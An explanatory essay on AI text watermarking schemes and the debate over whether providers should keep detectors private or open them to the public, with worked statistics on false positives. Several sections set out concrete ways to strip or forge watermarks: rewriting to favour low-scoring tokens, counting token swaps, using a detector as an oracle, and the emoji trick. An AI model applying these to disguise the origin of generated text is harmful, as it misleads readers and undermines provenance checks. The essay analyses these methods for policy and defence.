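# Who should hold the detection keys for AI text watermarks

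## How a text watermark is written and checked with a key

A text watermark is a pattern in the words a language model picks when several would fit. Readers cannot see it, but a program called a detector can find it with the right key, which is a secret number or set of numbers. The watermark adds no label or hidden characters to the text. Someone who detects it can conclude that the passage probably came from a particular company's model.

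Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, gave the first public account of the usual design in a 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He hoped to make it harder to plagiarize, mass-produce propaganda, or imitate a person's style in order to incriminate them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains to users that since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content.

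If only the provider can run the detector, everyone else has to trust the provider's results. Opening the detector to everyone would let people who want to remove the watermark from a text, or add it to one, test each attempt until it works.

### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. GPT's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens at the time of Aaronson's lecture. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could easily continue with "overcast" or "grey" but will almost never continue with "sugary". The sampler uses a random number to choose between the two likely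 words.

Entropy measures how much real choice there is at a given word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" there is almost none, because only "Mathematica" is right. A watermark is carried by the random draws, so it can act only where there is some entropy. Anthropic tells its users that code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing. Aaronson, however, answering a reader under his post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026), thought most code should have plenty of entropy, given the free choice of variable names and spacing and the many small problems with more than one valid solution.

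### Replacing the dice

The common design changes the source of the randomness used to choose each token and leaves the model unchanged. The provider's software feeds the key and the preceding few tokens into a pseudorandom function. This function always returns the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. It produces a number r between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine which token is drawn. A scheme that uses the same secret key to write and detect the mark is called a secret-key watermark.

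To check a text, the detector recomputes r for each token and tests whether the values are suspiciously high. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define the detector as a function that takes only the key and the tokens and outputs 0 or 1, without access to the prompt or the model. Detection therefore works even if someone copies an answer without the question, because r depends only on the key and the nearby words, which are copied with the answer. Leaving out the question does change the model's probabilities, as a reader of Aaronson's blog objected, but the detector doesn't use them.

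Computing r from the nearby words also helps the detector handle edits. If a provider tied r to a token's position in the text instead, deleting one sentence would make the detector compute the wrong r for every token after it. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, describe using a sliding window of preceding tokens as the common practice because it lets the detector realign by itself.

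### Gumbel-max sampling, worked through

Aaronson's scheme goes by the name of Gumbel-max sampling. At each position it runs as follows.

1. The model assigns every candidate token a probability p.
2. The pseudorandom function takes the key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate, and returns r for that candidate.
3. The sampler computes r^(1/p) for each candidate and outputs the token with the largest result.

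Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.399 and "sugary" 0.001, and the key and preceding words produce r values of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.99. The three results are then about 0.13, 0.57 and 0.00004, so the sentence continues with "grey". "Sugary" had the highest r but the lowest result, because its low probability meant raising 0.99 to the thousandth power. Different preceding words would give different r values, and over many contexts "overcast" would be chosen 60 percent of the time, as it would with ordinary random sampling.

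Fernandez and colleagues prove that choosing the token with the largest r^(1/p) selects each token with the probability p that the model gave it. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, then −log r behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, once a minute on average. Dividing by p gives the waiting time for an alarm that goes off p times a minute on average. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is the one whose alarm rings first. Because the rates add up to one, the chance that a given alarm rings first is its rate, p.

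A watermark with this property is called distortion-free because it leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, either exactly or as far as anyone without the key can tell. However, the proof covers only one token at a time. If the same few words recur within an answer, the same r values recur with them, and the text can fall into loops. To prevent this, Dathathri, See and colleagues turn the watermark off wherever the preceding window has already occurred (*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, 2024).

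The detector's score for a text of n tokens is

S = the sum, over all n tokens, of −log(1 − r)

with natural logarithms. A token with r = 0.80 adds 1.61 to the score and one with r = 0.30 adds only 0.36. Someone who wrote without the key chose words that have no relation to r. For such a text each term follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the sum of n independent terms follows what statisticians call a Gamma(n,1) distribution. Its mean is n and its standard deviation is the square root of n. For 200 tokens that makes a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14.

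A 200-token text that scores 260 has a p-value of about 0.00005 under the Gamma(200,1) distribution, meaning that an unmarked text of the same length has about a one in 20,000 chance of scoring at least that high. To get a yes-or-no verdict, the provider has to set a false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold is about 247, so the detector flags this text. It would also flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked texts of the same length.

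The p-value is not the probability that a human wrote the text. A high score means the provider's model was probably involved at some stage, and Anthropic concedes that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A low score doesn't establish human authorship either, because the text could have come from another company's model, which would have used a different key or no watermark.

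A marked text's score depends on its entropy. In the derivation by Fernandez and colleagues, a token to which the model gave probability p adds on average 1 to the score if p was 1, 1.5 if p was a half, and 2.08 if p was a quarter. A token that was certain to appear therefore adds the same on average as a token in unmarked text. A marked passage with 80 certain tokens and 120 even choices between two candidates averages 80 + 180 = 260, as in the example. With only 40 even choices among the 200 tokens, the average drops to 220. About one unmarked text in twelve scores that high, so a threshold low enough to catch the passage would flag too many unmarked texts to be usable.

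These probabilities hold only if the statistical test is right, and early tests often weren't. Researchers commonly approximated the score's distribution with a bell curve, which for the score of 260 gives a probability of about one in 90,000 when the exact figure is one in 20,000. Earlier studies had used around 500 unmarked samples. Fernandez and colleagues ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia texts under each of ten keys and found far more false positives than the theory predicted, partly because of repeated text. One unmarked passage about a genus of thrips, full of repeated formatting tokens, had a p-value of 10^-21 on one test. Once they used the exact distributions and counted each repeated run of tokens only once, the measured and predicted rates agreed for every scheme that took at least one preceding token into account. They were concerned about cases such as a student falsely accused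 of cheating, and many such cases would arise if strangers could use the detector.

### Green lists and tournaments

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method. The preceding token seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of every green token before the scores are converted to probabilities. The bonus makes green tokens more likely to be chosen where many words are about equally good, but it changes almost nothing where one word is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack". The detector counts green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100, and a threshold of 128 gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. In a test on a small model, 98.4 percent of marked texts cleared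 that threshold. Those that did not were mostly low-entropy passages, typically text the model had memorized. Because the bonus changes the probabilities, the method is not distortion-free.

SynthID-Text, the scheme that Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, picks each token by a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens produce a seed, which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round. In a three-round tournament, the sampler draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher number for that round advances, and a coin toss breaks ties. Four candidates remain after the first round and two after the second, and the winner of the third appears in the text. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. The detector averages the 0s and 1s for the tokens in a text, and this average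 is about a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. With two candidates per match, the scheme is distortion-free for each token. Larger matches give a stronger mark but reduce quality somewhat. When Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the two-candidate version, the rates of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percent.

### One secret for reading, writing and erasing

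In all of these schemes, the sampler and the detector perform the same calculation. Reading the mark requires computing r for the words in a text, and anyone who can do that can also compute r for words that are not in the text yet.

That is enough to write the mark. The holder of the key can run any language model, choose each token by the largest r^(1/p), and produce text that the provider's detector will flag, without using the provider's model. Erasing the mark takes one change to the formula. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second model rewrites a marked text and picks each token by the largest (1 − r)^(1/p), which favors tokens that score low. The rewritten text is still fluent because the choice still depends on the model's probabilities.

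The key holder can also remove or forge a watermark by editing the text by hand. In the weather sentence, replacing "grey" with "overcast" lowers the score by 1.25 points. Eleven swaps of that size would bring the text that scored 260 below 247. Fewer might be enough, because each swap also changes the r values of the next few tokens, which then fall back to an average of one point each. To forge a watermark in an unmarked text with the average score of 200, the key holder would need to add 47 points. That would take about 38 swaps that each raise the score by 1.25 points, chosen with some extra care because each swap also affects the scores of the words after it. The detector can't distinguish the forged text from a genuinely watermarked one because it computes only the score.

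Digital signatures, a standard tool in cryptography, use two linked keys, one for signing and one for checking. The signer keeps the signing key secret and uses it to turn a document into a short string of digits, the signature. The checking key is public. Anyone can use it to confirm that the signature belongs to the document, but it gives no practical help in signing another one. Anthropic already uses signatures for files. Images that Claude produces carry a signed note in their metadata. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a free checker reads this note, whereas detection of the text watermark is in a private preview for eligible organizations.

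Ordinary signatures do not transfer easily to prose. An image's signed note travels alongside the image data, but a paragraph copied into an email leaves any such note behind. A signature also stops matching as soon as one character changes, whereas a watermark is supposed to survive some editing. A publicly detectable watermark would combine the two. Only the provider could write the mark, but anyone could run the detector because it would contain no secret. Cryptographers have tried to make such a watermark by building signatures into the word choices.

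### Removal, forgery and robustness

Removal, which some researchers call stripping or scrubbing, means changing a marked text so that the detector no longer flags it. Forgery, or spoofing, means making the detector flag a text that the provider's model did not write.

Robustness is how much editing a mark survives, and a figure for it means little without the kind of edit tested. Aaronson expected his scheme to withstand a few inserted or deleted words and some reordered sentences, but not a paraphrase by another AI. Fernandez and colleagues replaced tokens at random with probability 0.3. When r depended on a window of one preceding token, detection of Gumbel-max texts fell from 66 to 20 percent at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With a window of four tokens, it fell from 71 to 6 percent, because each replaced token changes the r values for every token whose window includes it. A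 short window therefore makes a mark more robust, but also easier for outsiders to work out from samples of marked text, since there are fewer combinations to learn.

Unforgeability is the guarantee that nobody without the signing key can produce new text that passes detection. None of the schemes above offers it. They have no separate signing key, so any protection against forgery depends on keeping their one key secret.

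### Publishing the algorithm, the key or a service

"Releasing the detector" can refer to different acts, one of which is publishing the algorithm. Google DeepMind did this for SynthID-Text in October 2024 through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code. Publishing the algorithm reveals nothing about any particular provider's watermark. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) tells developers to generate 20 to 30 random numbers as their own keys and store them privately, because others may otherwise be able to replicate the watermark. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told Axios, in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), that developers could "introduce their own private key".

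So the public code cannot check text from Google's own Gemini models. Developers preparing their paperwork for the EU rules learned this in a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* A reply on Google's behalf said that the open-source detector works only for models that people host themselves with their own keys, and that no public tool checks text from the hosted Gemini models. Earlier in the thread, a respondent had said that text from the Gemini API carried no watermark and later said that it did, but the developers could not test either answer.

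Publishing the key is a far larger step, since it lets anyone detect, add and remove the watermark. The basic version of the green-list scheme is equivalent to publishing the key, because its hash function contains no secret. Kirchenbauer and colleagues intended third parties such as social media platforms to be able to run the detector themselves.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a private mode, in which the key stays on the provider's server and outsiders send in text for checking. If anyone can use the service, it is also a public detector, though the key stays secret. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an outsider would have to submit about 2.5 billion tokens to reconstruct every green list if the window is one token, and about 6 × 10^18 if it is three. Changing the detector's result for a single text takes far fewer, so they warn that the provider must watch for users who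 send many slight variants of the same passage.

How much each query helps such a user depends on the detector access level, which is what the detector shows in return. Milis and colleagues distinguish four levels. With no detector, an attacker edits blindly. With a yes-or-no verdict, the attacker can see when to stop. The third level gives a score or p-value for the whole text, and the fourth gives a separate score for each token, which shows the attacker which words are worth changing. The last two are nearly equivalent in practice, because an attacker who sees only the overall p-value can estimate a token's contribution by comparing the p-values with and without it.

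## The case for restricting who can run the detector

People who favor restricted access want each provider to run its own detector, or to give only vetted users access to it. They argue mainly that an open detector would let people check whether they had succeeded in removing or forging a watermark, and that someone who doesn't understand the detector's errors could use it to accuse innocent people.

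### What each answer gives away

Xiang Li, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, is the first author of the paper on textGrain, the text watermark that OpenAI announced on October 5, 2026. Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, asked him why OpenAI had not opened its detector to everyone. Li answered that an attacker with unlimited access could keep rewriting and resubmitting a text until the detector no longer found the watermark, which would make the watermark useless.

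Cryptographers call a system like this an oracle, because it answers questions about a secret without revealing it. With enough answers, an attacker can still defeat the protection the secret provides. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a message protected by RSA, a standard encryption method, by sending a server many altered versions of the message and noting which ones it accepted as correctly formatted.

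Someone who edits the 200-token text from the earlier example without a detector doesn't know that it scores 260 or that the threshold is 247. To be safe, they have to change more than necessary, which usually makes the writing worse. With a detector that reports only a verdict, they can stop editing once the text is no longer flagged. If it also reports the score, they can see that one replacement lowered the score from 260 to 258.75 and that another raised it.

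A forger gets the same help from a score. A bare yes-or-no verdict helps less, because ordinary unmarked text scores around 200 and almost any small change leaves the verdict at "no".

### The sensitivity attack on images

Researchers worked out this problem for images in the late 1990s, when film studios and record companies wanted players that would refuse to play unauthorized copies. Every player would have needed a detector, and every owner could have experimented with it at home for as long as they liked. Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described the danger in 1997, and Ton Kalker, Linnartz and others further analyzed what became known as the sensitivity attack in 1998.

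A typical image detector of that period compared the brightness of the pixels with a secret pattern of small increases and decreases. It added up how well they agreed and reported a watermark if the total passed a threshold. A slight change to an image could flip the verdict only when the total was very close to the threshold, and the flip revealed something about the secret pattern where the image was changed. Even with only yes-or-no answers, an attacker could estimate the pattern using a number of tests that grew roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. A computer can run that many tests, although it could never guess the whole pattern at once.

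One proposed remedy was to give the detector a different key from the one used to write the mark. Miller's *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?* (2002) concluded that separate keys alone were not enough to let the public detect a watermark without also letting them remove it. One reason is that the sensitivity attack needs only the detector's answers, not the key.

The argument applies differently to text. Every replaced word is visible and may change the meaning, whereas nobody notices a slightly brighter pixel. But a page of text has only a few hundred words, while an image may have a million pixels, so there is much less to test. People can also remove or forge text watermarks without a detector, usually with some loss of quality, so the oracle argument concerns only the extra help a detector gives. Milis and colleagues call this extra help the standard reason for keeping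 detectors private, and point out that watermarking researchers had assumed it without measuring it.

### Detection services for text

When Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the private mode in 2023, they warned about users who submit many variants of one passage. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, tested what such users could achieve. They built a detection service that returned a numerical score for each submitted text and tried it with three watermarking schemes, including green lists.

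On one of the two small open models tested, at least 85 percent of attempts to remove or forge the watermark succeeded for every scheme, averaging about 1.5 to 3 queries per token. For a 200-token text with a green-list watermark, removal takes roughly 480 queries and forgery 590. This is far less work than reconstructing every green list, because the attacker only needs to learn how the watermark treats the words in one text.

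These results depend on the service returning a score. A service that gave only verdicts would reveal less per query. For removal, Pang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could see the model's five most likely tokens at each position and their probabilities, as some commercial services allow. They call it an open question whether detection services should be public, and much of their work on the subject is about how to make a public one safer.

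### Noisy answers, rate limits and identity checks

Their main proposal is for the service to add a random amount to each score before returning it. The amount has to be large enough to hide the effect of replacing a single token. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member.

If a green-list watermark makes half the vocabulary green and each token's list depends on the token before it, replacing one token changes the number of green tokens by at most two, because it affects only that token and the next. Pang and colleagues chose a noise setting equivalent to roughly eight green tokens in a 200-token text. For a marked text with 142 green tokens, the service might return a score equivalent to 135 or 149. The user can't tell whether the last replacement helped, but both scores are above the threshold of 128, so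 the service still gives the right verdict.

A user could average out ordinary random noise by submitting the same text a hundred times. Pang and colleagues therefore compute the noise from the text and a secret key, so the same text always gets the same noisy score and resubmitting it reveals nothing new.

In their test with green lists, the noise lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.2 to 97.2 percent and the success rate of forgery from 98 percent to zero. Honest users would get about one more wrong answer in every hundred texts. The noise gives less protection against removal of the watermark, because a user who can't learn anything from the scores chooses more or less at random among the model's likely words, and random choices already weaken the watermark. A user could also replace several tokens at a time so that their combined effect stands out from the noise, although this would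 take many more queries.

Because of these gaps, Pang and colleagues recommend that services also limit how many queries each user can make, look for suspicious patterns and verify users' identities. With a limit of 20 queries a day, one person would need 24 days to make the 480 queries in the example above. Someone with 24 accounts could make them in a day, so a rate limit needs identity checks to work.

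Rate limits do much less against a person who rewrites a whole text with another model and only needs to check whether the result passes, which might take five queries. A teacher checking 30 essays needs 30, so any limit strict enough to stop the first person would also stop the teacher. This is the best argument for choosing users as well as limiting their queries. Li similarly says in the interview with Fan that even if OpenAI widened access later, he thinks it would have to restrict both who can use the detector and how often, and explain how to interpret the results.

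### How often a flag is wrong

The other main reason for restriction applies even without attackers. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 500 carry a watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target false positive rate of 1 percent, textGrain caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology.

At those rates, the detector catches 400 of the 500 marked essays. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,500 unmarked ones, which is 95. Of the 495 flagged essays, then, 19 percent are false alarms. A flagged student is 81 percent likely to have used the model, but a lecturer who has heard that the detector is wrong only 1 percent of the time might conclude that the likelihood is 99 percent.

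The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how common watermarked essays are and how well the watermark has survived editing. The table applies different assumptions to the same 10,000 essays.

| Assumption | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 marked essays, 80% caught, 1% false positive rate | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| Only 100 marked essays | 80 | 99 | 55% |
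| 500 marked essays with a quarter of the words changed, 17% caught | 85 | 95 | 53% |
| 500 marked essays, 0.1% false positive rate, half caught | 250 | about 10 | 4% |

Rijo reports the 17 percent in the third row as OpenAI's own result for edited text. Students who edit are caught less often, but the number of students wrongly flagged stays the same. The detection rate in the last row is an assumption, because a stricter threshold always makes the detector miss more marked texts, but how many more depends on their length and entropy.

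That last row is also the main difficulty for the argument. A stricter threshold cuts false flags from 95 to about 10, and the university could impose it without excluding anyone from using the detector. Vetting users leaves the number at 95, because an approved researcher who runs the same essays through the same detector gets the same flags as an untrained lecturer. Restricting access does reduce false flags overall, but only because people check fewer texts.

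*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests a way to choose the threshold. The study tested four detectors that look for signs of AI writing without using a watermark. An organization sets a cap on the rate of false accusations it will tolerate, then compares how much AI text each detector catches within that cap. Only one of the four, Pangram, met a cap of 0.5 percent without losing its ability to catch AI text. In the university example, that cap would allow about 48 false flags. Some of these detectors are commercial products, so a lecturer without access to a watermark detector can still use one of them to accuse a student. Keeping watermark detectors private might push people toward tools that make more mistakes.

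However, opening every company's detector could make the problem worse. Each detector recognizes only its own company's watermark, so a thorough lecturer would have to run all of them. If four detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked essays, and their mistakes are independent, an unmarked essay has a 3.9 percent chance (1 − 0.99^4) of being flagged by at least one. The 9,500 unmarked essays would produce about 374 false alarms, nearly as many as the 400 true flags. To get the overall rate back to 1 percent, the lecturer would need to set each detector's false alarm rate to about 0.25 percent. A trained user might know to do that, but most people probably wouldn't.

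Vetting and training would help most when the detector correctly finds a watermark but the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that a detector could flag a mostly human-written passage because the writer used AI to edit it. The watermark is present in that case, so a stricter threshold might not help. Somebody has to check what the university allows before concluding that a student broke a rule.

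### The reasons OpenAI gave in October 2026

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and says views about their responsible uses are "still developing". The company decided to offer detector access first to researchers and expert organizations, whose applications it considers case by case. According to Rijo, OpenAI cited "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the detector off the public web at launch. Even approved users learn only whether the detector found an OpenAI watermark. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) calls the risk of errors "one reason" for the limits, so there may have been others.

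OpenAI lets anyone check whether images and audio came from its models, but Rijo reports that it treats text differently because of "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited". That is a good reason to expect a detector to miss some watermarks, and people might well take a negative result as proof that a person wrote the text.

OpenAI had worried about the oracle problem before. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT written content* reported that the company hesitated over an earlier watermark, partly because others might reverse engineer it and release an app to neutralize it if OpenAI deployed a detector widely. The company also had commercial reasons to hesitate. In its surveys, 69 percent of ChatGPT users expected false accusations of cheating, and 30 percent said they would probably switch to a rival if OpenAI deployed the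 tool. That threat is a reason not to watermark at all, whoever holds the detector.

The reasons OpenAI gave in 2026 could weaken if later versions made fewer errors and the public came to understand the results better. Li's argument would still apply to a detector that never made a mistake, and a more accurate detector would give an attacker more reliable feedback.

### Relying on the provider's answer

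When access is restricted, outsiders have "no independent way to confirm the result", as ArentFox Schiff tells its clients. An accused student can't repeat the test, or run it on essays they wrote before chatbots existed to see whether their style triggers false positives. The provider may also have an interest in the outcome, for example if someone claims that its model wrote a defamatory passage.

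Approved researchers could make up for some of this. They could run the detector on a large collection of texts known to be unmarked and publish how many it flagged, much as Fernandez and colleagues did for earlier detectors. OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let anyone measure its error rates with their own key. Neither step would tell an outsider whether a particular text carries OpenAI's watermark. Milis and colleagues write that people depend on each provider to grant access to its detector for that.

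Aaronson is among those who find this unsatisfactory. He was "gratified" that the EU had passed its law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools, as Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise...*

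## The case for letting anyone run the detector

Aaronson was disappointed that Google put a watermark into Gemini's text but let only a few users run the detector. In August 2026 he wrote that this made the watermark "of limited use to my academic colleagues", who had been begging him for a way to find out whether their students were using AI to cheat. He mostly sends them to Pangram, which looks at writing style instead of a watermark.

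Vetted access could meet part of this complaint. Educational organizations can apply to use Anthropic's text detector, so a university could check essays for its staff. A parent, or a lecturer whose university hasn't applied, would still have no access. The public seems to want some kind of tool. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported AI detection by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2024). But people can support a detection tool without wanting everyone to have it.

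Some arguments for a public detector apply even to a free website where people paste in text, but others apply only to a detector that people can run on their own computers.

### Messages that nobody has disguised

The oracle argument is about people who want to defeat the detector, but Milis and colleagues point out that a lot of AI text comes from people who don't. More and more of these people use personal agents, which write and send messages on their behalf. Someone who gets an email might like to know whether a person or an agent wrote it, and can currently only guess from the style. Milis and colleagues expect much of this text to circulate unaltered, although they don't estimate how much.

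If they are right, it matters less that a determined person can remove a watermark. Someone whose AI agent declines a meeting, for example, has no reason to run the reply through a paraphraser first.

The reply may be too short to check, however. According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, because it holds too little signal. Milis and colleagues also hope a public detector would help against fraud. It would catch careless fraudsters, but careful ones can use a model without a watermark. Nobody should therefore trust an email just because the detector found nothing.

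### Checking for every company's watermark

A person who receives a suspicious paragraph usually doesn't know which company's model might have written it. Other media already have a partial solution. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on October 7, 2026, and it checks photos, video and audio, but not text, for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

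*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, calls this property interoperability and concludes that no way of marking text can achieve it unless the providers cooperate. One of its proposals is a central website, run by a trusted authority, that providers could join voluntarily. The site would first look for signed metadata. If it found none, it would send the text to each participating provider's detector and collect the results.

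Milis and colleagues want providers to release part of their detectors instead. An email service or social network could then build several companies' detectors into its own software and check messages without asking anyone's permission. Its users wouldn't need an account with any AI company. As in the university example, the service would need a stricter threshold for each detector it added.

### Measuring the detector's mistakes

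Outsiders can't measure the error rate of a detector they can't run. According to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026), most people still couldn't test for Claude's watermark in November 2026. Miessler wrote in *Where an AI Watermark Can Hide in Plain Text* that even the modest claim that Claude processed a text at some point rested on "a detector no one outside Anthropic has seen". Eligible organizations can use that detector now, but Anthropic's help page gives no error rates.

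OpenAI publishes its own measurements. Fan reports that replacing 10 percent of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms lowers textGrain's detection rate from 92 to 66 percent, and that the detector does noticeably worse on mathematics. The public cannot repeat these measurements on ChatGPT's real watermark.

Style-based detectors show how outside testing can work. Jabarian and Imas could compare four of them because the tools are open to people outside the companies that make them. An anonymous reader of Aaronson's blog tried Pangram on a children's book the reader's wife had written, and Pangram attributed the whole first chapter and large parts of other chapters to AI. One anecdote is weak evidence about Pangram's overall accuracy, but the family could at least find out how the tool classified the book.

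Even after OpenAI releases textGrain's code, tests with other keys would miss errors that depend on OpenAI's key. Under a fixed key, the same words always get the same r values, so a standard legal notice gets the same score every time someone submits it. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, about one unmarked notice in a hundred would score above the threshold by chance, and the detector would flag that notice whenever anyone submitted it. With a different key, the detector would flag different notices, so testers have to run it with OpenAI's key to find the notices it wrongly flags.

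An audit could also compare error rates across groups of writers. In 2024, OpenAI worried that text watermarking might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*. There is some reason to expect equal error rates for text written without a chatbot, because the r values don't depend on a writer's style or fluency. But Fernandez and colleagues found that repetition can distort the statistics, and some kinds of writing are more repetitive than others.

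The bigger differences probably come from how people use chatbots and which language they write in. People writing in a second language may be more likely to have a chatbot correct or translate their work, which leaves a real watermark in a text whose ideas are their own. The detector could also catch a larger share of marked texts in some languages than in others. Li told Fan that settings tuned on English can't simply be reused for Chinese.

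Such an audit takes a lot of texts. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked essays by one group and 2 percent by another. An auditor would need about 2,300 essays from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Checking them all on a public website with a limit of 20 queries a day would take more than seven months. A vetted researcher with a higher limit might finish in an afternoon, which is a fair argument for restricted access. But the provider would then choose its own auditors, and it might leave out a persistent critic.

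### Removal is already easy

People who favor openness often say that it would do little harm, because anyone who wants to remove a text watermark can already do so. For example, Aaronson says a user can translate the text into French and back, have an open model paraphrase it, or ask the chatbot to put emojis between the words and then delete them. The emoji trick works because the sampler computes each r from the preceding few tokens, emojis included. Once the user deletes the emojis, the detector computes r from different tokens and gets unrelated values.

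None of these methods needs a detector, but having one could still make removal much easier. Milis and colleagues found in experiments that a detector helps with removal mainly when the attacker wants to change very little. The argument also doesn't apply to forgery. Paraphrasing a text doesn't put OpenAI's watermark into it, so a public detector might give forgers help they don't have today.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good* (2026) that watermarking text is worthwhile even though the watermark is easy to remove. The essay assumes that anyone will be able to check for the watermark. He thinks the extra effort of removing it will put most people off, and that those who do remove it will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know they were breaking a rule. If a student removes it by rewriting everything in their own words, he counts that as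 a success.

Mowshowitz's main evidence is Pangram. Anyone can use it, so anyone could keep rewriting a text and testing it again until Pangram classifies it as human-written. Mowshowitz says that "approximately no one does" this and that people simply get caught. According to a Brookings Institution guide, the goal for watermarks is similarly modest. They should make evasion take enough effort that most AI-generated content stays identifiable, but they are likely to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

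The Pangram comparison is useful because it concerns a detector that is already open, but it has a serious weakness. Mowshowitz hears about the people who got caught, while a student who tested an essay five times and handed in the version that passed would look to him like a student who wrote it alone. More people could also try to evade detection once software can do it for them. Milis and colleagues found a free tool on GitHub that tries to remove watermarks by having a chatbot rephrase the text.

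Mowshowitz accepts that people could build removal tools that check their output with the public detector, and that a cheat could then cite the negative result as a defense. He expects Pangram and human readers to recognize most of these texts anyway. He writes that Google has had a public detector for over two years, which would make Gemini a second test of his prediction. But the code Google released can't check text from its hosted Gemini models, so that test hasn't happened.

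### People who misread the result

Many people who used a public detector wouldn't understand its limits. United Nations University points out that professors, hiring managers and courts won't read Anthropic's help pages before acting on a result. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, complains that people like simple scores and assume an average applies to every case.

Milis and colleagues agree that users without technical training may misinterpret a detector, so they propose a public website that explains each result clearly. Mowshowitz is less concerned. He expects people to get used to watermarks quickly and thinks that giving them more information is usually good. Worried writers could run their own work through the detector before submitting it. He also expects the error rate to be "very, very low", and much lower than that of a person guessing whether a text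 is AI-written.

The detector should be compared with lecturers' guesses, because lecturers already suspect students on the basis of style, and withholding the detector doesn't stop them. But its reliability depends on the threshold. Even at OpenAI's target of 1 percent false positives, a large share of the flags can be wrong when few of the essays carry a watermark. Writers can check their own work only if access is open. This would help honest people who fear a false accusation, but it would help cheats in the same way, since both want to know whether their text will pass.

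Public familiarity with the detector may still be the best long-term answer. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* argues that watermarks need a shared social understanding, and people will find it hard to develop one around a tool they have never used.

### Private texts and disputes with the provider

A free website would be enough for most of these purposes, but *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes two arguments that a website would not satisfy.

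Their first argument is about privacy. A patient who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send the summary to an AI company. Unless that company's model wrote it, the check gives the company medical information it never had. According to Fan, OpenAI's detector doesn't reveal who generated a text or what they asked for. That protects the person who used the chatbot, but the patient still has to hand over the summary. The central website in Puccetti's study could make this worse by passing the summary to every participating provider.

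The second argument concerns conflicts of interest. Suppose a court has to decide whether a company's model wrote a defamatory article. If only the company can run the detector, the court has to rely on the defendant for the evidence. Letting everyone use the detector through the company's website doesn't solve this, because the company still controls the results and could change the result for one particular text.

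The patient could run a copy of the detector on their own computer and check the summary without sending it anywhere. A court's expert could check the article and also generate new text with the company's model to confirm that the detector recognizes it. A positive result would then be evidence that didn't depend on the company's word. A negative result would be much weaker evidence, since somebody might have paraphrased the article before publishing it.

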